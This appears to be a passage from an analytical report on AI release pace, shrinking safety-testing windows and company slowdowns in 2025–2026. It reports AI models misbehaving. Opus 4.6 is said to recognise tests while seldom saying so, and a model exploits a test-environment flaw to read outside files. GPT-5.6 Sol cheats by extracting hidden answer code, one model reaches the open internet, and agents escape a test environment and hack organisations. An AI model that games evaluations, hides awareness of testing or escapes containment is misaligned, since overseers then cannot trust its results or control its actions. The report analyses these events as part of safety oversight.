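The result depends heavily on which models are on the list. Adding one coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, raises OpenAI's count to four out of nine, which only four of the 69 rearranged calendars match, so an ordinary result becomes a suggestive one. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record on Epoch's index, which is a reason to include it, but adding it because it came out on the same day as Opus 4.6 would be choosing the data to fit the conclusion.

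With so few launches, the test could also easily miss a company that times only some of its releases to answer rivals. And a clear result wouldn't prove intent, because two companies might both hurry to launch before the same holiday or conference. A planned date recorded before the rival's announcement is much better evidence, since it shows whether the launch moved and by how much. Insiders have described such plans for ChatGPT and GPT-5.2, but the dates alone don't show whether Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 5 were timed to answer rivals.

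## Whether faster releases have cut safety testing

A company that brings a launch forward has to shorten some stage of its work, and safety testing is one of the few it can shorten. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4, but two years later it reportedly gave some testers less than a week with o3. Testing time hasn't declined steadily, though. METR spent one week on GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and three weeks on GPT-5 that summer, even though OpenAI's releases were getting closer together. There is stronger evidence that many tests reveal less about newer models than they did about older ones, so the same number of days gives less assurance.

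### From half a year to a few days

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI and covers all the safety work before launch. The long period was useful because, according to Windows Central's summary of a Financial Times report, some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing anonymous insiders, that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's preparedness tests into about a week. These tests cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Windows Central added that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

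Other testing of GPT-4o took much longer. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen points out that outside red-teamers had versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May, and continued testing until late June. Both one week and ten weeks are therefore defensible figures for the length of pre-launch testing, depending on which tests one counts.

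The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week and that one called this "reckless". Insiders said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

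Some of the complaints were about which models OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking how dangerous its models could become if someone trained them further for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping this commitment. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff objected that the company tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then released a different version (Outsource Accelerator).

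OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It said no agreed standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practice and published what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the fall in testing time, because the first figure covers a whole programme of safety work and the second is the time that some individual testers had. Some of o3's testing also took longer than a few days. METR's work spanned 15 days according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), and METR itself reported three weeks. Still, eight sources are hard to dismiss, and in the published replies OpenAI defended the short windows without denying them. OpenAI probably did cut the time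 for some important tests between 2023 and 2025, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

### How long outside evaluators get

No one has published how long any outside group had access to GPT-4, so a direct comparison can only start in 2024. The table uses a list that miclchen compiled with Claude's help and spot-checked. The entries for o3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.6 match the original documents. The last column gives the time from the end of testing, or from the evaluator's preliminary results, to the launch.

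| Model | Released | Evaluator | Stated time | Days left before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Not stated |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week | Not stated |
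| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 14 |

The time METR had with OpenAI's models grew until GPT-5 and then fell a little. The time the UK institute had with Anthropic's models fell sharply with Opus 4.6. Neither trend is reliable with so few cases, and the list leaves out models without published figures.

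Nearly all these periods are shorter than current standards recommend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Only the period for GPT-5 comes close. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July, 20 business days before the launch, but it isn't clear whether METR had access throughout.

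A company that releases a flagship every two months could still give evaluators those 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, if it shared the model early enough. The evaluators would have more trouble, because they work with several companies. The average number of models that an outside group would have to test at once is

$$n = \frac{\text{days of testing per model}}{\text{days between releases}}$$

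Segreto's pooled intervals between flagship releases were 38 days in 2023 and 8 in early 2026. At those rates, a group that spent 28 days testing each flagship would have had, on average, fewer than one model to test at a time in 2023 and 3.5 in early 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6 and apparently did only ten hours of manual testing on GPT-5.3 Codex, which was released the same day. More testing staff could solve this problem without any company slowing its releases.

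Evaluators have been fairly open about the effects of short access. METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. It expected more effort to bring out better performance (Briefly). Anthropic said the UK institute was given access to Sonnet 4.5 at fairly short notice.

An evaluator can also have less time with the right version of a model than the stated time suggests. METR published a log of its two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of its reported results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary version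 of the report on 14 November.

Outside testers can also lose access to models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The decision worried people in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. Some outside testing still happened, since Anthropic reported that a partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

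### How Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tests meant to catch it if used this way. It also warned that staff working to compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

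Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of any. The second reason is partly circular, since the search for such goals relied in part on an evaluation that the model had helped to repair. However, in the main automated audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour, a version of the older Opus 4.5 ran and scored the conversations. Using an older model for the debugging too would have removed much of the concern, though it might have slowed the work.

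Many of the tests had also become too easy for the model. It solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its current cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress. The same was true of most of its automated tests of AI research ability and of its automated tests for the higher of two levels of biological risk.

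This mattered most for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below set cutoffs on its tests, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. In one task, speeding up code for AI chips, it achieved a 427-fold improvement with experimental software around it. The cutoff was 300-fold, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

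Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, 11 thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher even after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Three thought this likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, and Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was 0 out of 16.

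Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but the card describes no similar follow-up with the 11 whose answers allowed the release to proceed. Mowshowitz suspected that the follow-up with the other five might have reminded them how important it was not to say yes. The survey also asked whether the model more likely than not met the threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that ruling something out requires more than thinking it unlikely. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

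Outside testing didn't fill the gap. The UK institute used its three days to look for attempts by the model to sabotage safety research and found none. It tested an early snapshot, but later confirmed that its findings seemed to apply to the final model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and a second on 26 January. During Apollo's testing, the model often said it was probably being tested, so ordinary results would have meant little. Designing better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

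Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give a reliable answer about the next generation of models. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, called Anthropic's reliance on staff opinion "objectively nuts", but added that the company and its competitors faced almost no pressure to do better.

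However, Mowshowitz thought releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision. A mistake about AI R&D-4 would also have had limited consequences, because the threshold required only two safeguards: a level of security that Anthropic already had in place, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Anthropic had prepared a report to that standard anyway, and published it five days after the launch. The criticism is stronger as a warning about later models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

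### How testing has improved

Automated tests do a lot of work that people once did by hand. The audit of Opus 4.6 ran about 770 scenarios three times each, for roughly 2,400 investigations. A person who spent an hour on each investigation would need more than a year of full-time work. Anthropic also had groups of 20 automated investigators choose what to investigate, with each group building on the last group's findings, and repeated this about fifty times. It described the whole safety evaluation as the most comprehensive it had attempted.

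Developers now begin many tests before they finish a model. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safety training, and for dangerous abilities it generally reported the highest score from any snapshot. Testing snapshots saves time at the end and makes it less likely that the final model's refusals will hide an ability. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about checkpoints, because later training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Developers still have to run a few important tests on the version they release.

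OpenAI also does some testing earlier than it used to. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra for their own work, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended. A count of the days before public release would miss this. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI also gave evaluators far more access than usual to GPT-5. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, and METR could use AI to review the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation a big step forward.

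### What days, pages and test counts miss

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little the length of an evaluation may matter. METR (2026) had the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

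| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Another month with the same tasks would probably not have helped much, because the tasks were the problem. More time would have helped Apollo with Opus 4.6, but only because Apollo could have built new tests.

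The page count of a system card measures how much a developer reports rather than how much it tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300. A very short card is a bad sign, as with Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a long one can contain a lot that has little to do with safety. The Opus 4.6 card spends about 30 pages on ordinary capabilities such as financial analysis and web search, and reporting Apollo's decision not to give an assessment also adds to its length. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's cards are, which is more useful than comparing their length (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

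Counting tests has other problems. Repeating 770 scenarios three times gives less information about new situations than running 2,400 different scenarios would. Even the roughly 100,000 queries in the Opus 4.6 audit would have only about a 10% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a million queries, and Anthropic acknowledged it was bound to miss some very rare failures. A low count can also be reasonable. OpenAI (2026) generally applied its GPT-5.5 safety results to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference might matter.

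### Better measures of thoroughness

A thorough evaluation would probably have given a different result if the model had been dangerous. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If a model passes a test, the odds that it is dangerous change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}$$

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model would pass their test 90% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 1%. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well, it might pass 80% of the time, and a pass then lowers the estimate only to about 9%. Adding more tests that the model can recognise in the same way hardly helps.

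The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests but less likely to mention being in one. When the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 72% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5.

Developers can estimate how often a dangerous model would pass safety testing by deliberately training flawed models and seeing whether their testers catch them. When Anthropic tried this, automated scores alone could not reliably distinguish some dangerously misaligned models from merely erratic ones, and people had to read the conversations. A published catch rate, with the time and access the testers had, would be a better measure of an evaluation than its length. It would still be imperfect, since real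 faults may be subtler than planted ones.

Companies could also publish what result would have delayed a launch, which version each evaluator tested, what changed afterwards and how many days remained before launch to act on the findings. For the outside evaluations in the table with known dates, that was usually less than a week. That may be enough time to add a filter or postpone an announcement, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

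Some safety questions require access to a developer's internal work, which a longer testing period before launch would not in itself provide. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. To find out whether it had, evaluators would need to see how the company trains and monitors its models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let outsiders analyse three things: incidents inside the company and whether training might hide worse ones, whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Evaluators could do much of this work between launches, so short release intervals would interfere with it less than with pre-launch testing.

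## Whether holding back slows anyone else

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back publicly in 2026, so outsiders can check how their competitors responded. No competitor clearly postponed or hurried a release because of it. Giving a new model to selected partners before releasing it to the public, a cautious practice, did become more common, but OpenAI and Google did this for only about two weeks at a time.

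### What a company can hold back

Withholding a finished model delays public access but doesn't slow the growth of AI capability. The company has already made the advance, and its staff can keep using the model, including for research. Competitors also know that such a model is possible.

A model does not improve while its training is paused. How much the pause slows the company depends on how much it uses the freed chips and researchers on other models.

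Delaying a new pretraining run postpones the next base model, but customers may not notice for most of a year. If pretraining takes six months and post-training and testing take another three, starting in January instead of November moves the release from August to October. Until then, the company can keep releasing new versions of the base models it already has.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given capability level. Pausing or delaying a training run can count as pacing under that definition, but withholding a finished model can't.

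### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their own software. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

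Competitors kept releasing models after Anthropic held one back. Meta released Muse Spark the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 after nine days, so holding back one model hadn't slowed its other releases.

OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days and finished two weeks before the launch, so OpenAI must have had a testable version by about the start of April. OpenAI could still have moved the launch date a little in response. GPT-5.5 came 49 days after GPT-5.4, while the previous interval was 84 days. But no insider seems to have described a change of plan, the way insiders did for GPT-5.2.

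Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Fable 5 roughly tied with it. Waiting had probably lost Anthropic some sales, and it had not reduced OpenAI's incentive to keep releasing models.

### What a head start is worth

Withholding a model can still be useful if the right people get it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models when a head start for defenders is worth the delay. An AI company chooses how many weeks to give defenders, such as software makers, a new model before releasing it to everyone else. Until that release, attackers use the previous model.

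The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it. Each step has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding in any week, except shipping, which always takes one week. The average time to get through all the steps is

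$$\text{average weeks} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The paper's estimates of *p* for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give these averages for a single flaw, leaving out attacks that start from a shipped patch:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

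If the attacker and the defender both get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the defender ships the patch first. Keeping the model from everyone doesn't help the defender catch up.

In the full model, the company weighs the harm it prevents against a cost for every week of delay. Landolt and colleagues varied their capability estimates and found that giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which two AI models they compared. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start was about 24 weeks.

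The case for a head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a week of delay costs an AI company, so they assumed a figure, and a higher figure shortens the best head start. Their estimates of *p* came from five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to act as a different kind of security expert.

Their model also includes only one AI company. In reality, a head start ends when a competitor releases a model that is equally useful to attackers. If GPT-5.5 was such a model, defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted 16 days, less than a tenth of the recommended time. If GPT-5.5 was much weaker at hacking, the head start lasted longer. Either way, Anthropic couldn't decide its length alone, and a company that expects a competitor's launch within weeks has little reason to plan a six-month wait.

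Competitors later adopted shorter head starts. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to trusted partners 13 days before its general release, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its competitors feel pressure to copy it. But OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence on that decision.

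Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates might praise whatever they thought Anthropic wanted to hear. His larger objection was that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, when it could set the same example from second place.

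### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI first slowed down because of problems with its own models. On 7 August, its tests could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and the company slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this finding and the July break-in at Hugging Face as the two reasons for a wider slowdown.

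OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them with simulated attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's largest planned frontier run stayed on hold, but smaller training jobs continued.

The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. On the same chips, a job that used to take 100 days would take 120, so after 12 weeks OpenAI would have lost as much time on that work as in a two-week pause. Unlike the delay from a pause, this delay keeps growing unless OpenAI adds chips or reduces the computing that the monitoring requires.

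Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, but it doesn't seem to have taken the chance to speed up either. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, 60 days after Opus 5. Both intervals were slightly longer than the average for Anthropic's recent Opus models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after slowing it down. By then OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards.

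OpenAI's next pause came after a model in training reached the public internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

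OpenAI stopped one run first and the others later, so the full pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI also kept releasing finished models, launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days after it stopped the affected run.

Google gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI was still paused, and released it to the public on 13 October. Google had probably planned these dates before it heard of the pause. A competitor would have had little reason to wait anyway, because OpenAI had stopped to fix a fault in its own network controls. But the wider problem also affected Anthropic, which, as TechSpot noted, had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

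### Four endorsements in one day

Amodei had already backed pacing in July, when he signed the petition by AI company employees. On 9 September, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought companies might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable.

Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on the morning of 12 September. He warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was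 correct but the details still needed work.

None of them had committed to a date or a limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman later described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and expected it to be hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

The companies kept releasing models:

| Date in 2026 | Pause or statement | Release |
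|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops a training run, then pauses others | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends | |
| 13 October | | Gemini 4 Argon |
| 5 November | | GPT-6 Cyber |
| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | | Gemini 4 Carbon |
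| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | | Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to pretraining | |

(The date of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, comes from OpenAI's *Safety* news page.)

Nine models came out in less than ten weeks. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1, down from 84 days for the previous interval. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, up from 56 days for OpenAI's previous interval. The September pause could explain up to 11 of the 19 extra days, but OpenAI's intervals had varied by more than that earlier in the year.

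These releases don't show that the endorsements were empty. The companies had probably trained the base models for them before 12 September, and pacing concerns how quickly they build more capable models. If the endorsements had any effect, it should appear in the 2027 releases.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and better alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

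Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running frontier models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. Archimedes suspected that it might simply have finished pretraining a new generation of models and now needed its chips for post-training. Figures that Anthropic published four days later fit this suspicion, since they include an unreleased model from November with a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors. RogerDearnaley saw the reassignment of staff as a real sacrifice. The reassignment is better evidence of intent than the delay, because a company only between training runs would have no reason to take so many people off frontier work.

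Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei saw this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, the wait costs

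$$\text{days lost} = 14\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Waiting to use a model that speeds up research by 10% sets Anthropic back a little over one day, because its researchers can carry on with the old model. If the model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set Anthropic back seven days. The rule therefore hardly slows Anthropic now, but it would matter more if each model made the next one much faster to build. Even then, the delay could never exceed 14 days per model.

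It is too early to tell whether any competitor has responded to the delay. OpenAI published its proposal to limit superintelligence the same day, but in it Altman and Brockman also wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so they weren't asking companies to stop competing.

Anthropic's delay may have been a response to OpenAI's pauses. RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. Anthropic had seen no need to slow down in August, when OpenAI had only just paused. By November OpenAI had paused twice, and Anthropic could wait six weeks with less risk of falling behind. This is the most likely case in 2026 of one company's slowdown making another's easier, but only the order of events supports it. Amodei didn't give OpenAI's pauses as a reason, and Anthropic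 was also under growing pressure from its own staff and from politicians.

If Anthropic did respond to OpenAI's lost time, competitors might also respond to deliberate restraint, provided they can see it. Anthropic kept quiet about holding Claude back in 2022, so nobody could reciprocate. This time it announced the delay, but only after the original start date had passed.

### Objections to pacing

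The most common objection is that Chinese developers will catch up. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made this argument the day Amodei published his first essay. Amodei had already conceded part of it, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead.

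In his second essay, Amodei estimated that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay by every leading American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. A delay by Anthropic alone would use up less, since OpenAI and Google would keep working. Amodei's estimate is plausible, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July, a week after GPT-5.6's general release, so the gap is probably smaller on some tests.

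Some delays can also protect the lead. Anyone who stole a model's weights would erase that lead overnight, and Anthropic was waiting partly to make such theft harder. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and both supported three bills in Congress, including one on chip security. These replies are good reasons for short delays, but not for a pause of several years unless China joins in.

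Other critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect established firms. After the July petition, The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed this among the main criticisms, along with virtue signalling, and described them all as having merit. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know their motive.

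Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks asked, and some of its proposals are the opposite of what a company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with new rules to shield companies from lawsuits. However, he also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, which a small developer would find harder to afford than Anthropic would.

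A company can also gain from pacing without new regulation. A general slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking, and Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard when Anthropic announced its delay. A company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down and it doesn't. Both kinds of company can endorse pacing without giving anything up, which is a good reason to give the statements of 12 September less weight than Anthropic's reassigned staff or OpenAI's stopped training runs.

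Then there is the complaint that AI companies are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. RogerDearnaley's comment under StanislavKrym's post gives a reply with illustrative numbers. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic drops out, the chance is 60%. If it stays in and has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance is

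$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 80\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 60\% \approx 67\%$$

Staying in the race appears to raise the chance of a good outcome by about 7 percentage points. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the overall chance by more than 7 points, dropping out is better. The numbers also depend on Anthropic's belief that it is much safer than its competitors, which they would dispute. The argument only addresses dropping out completely, but a company can also slow down by six weeks and stay in the race, as Anthropic has just done.

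If competing companies agree among themselves to a longer slowdown, a court may treat the agreement as illegal collusion. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's first essay had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law that applied the same limits to every developer would avoid this problem. AI Futures Project earlier proposed that countries agree on pacing before passing strict rules at home, but now thinks it may be better to start with American regulation.
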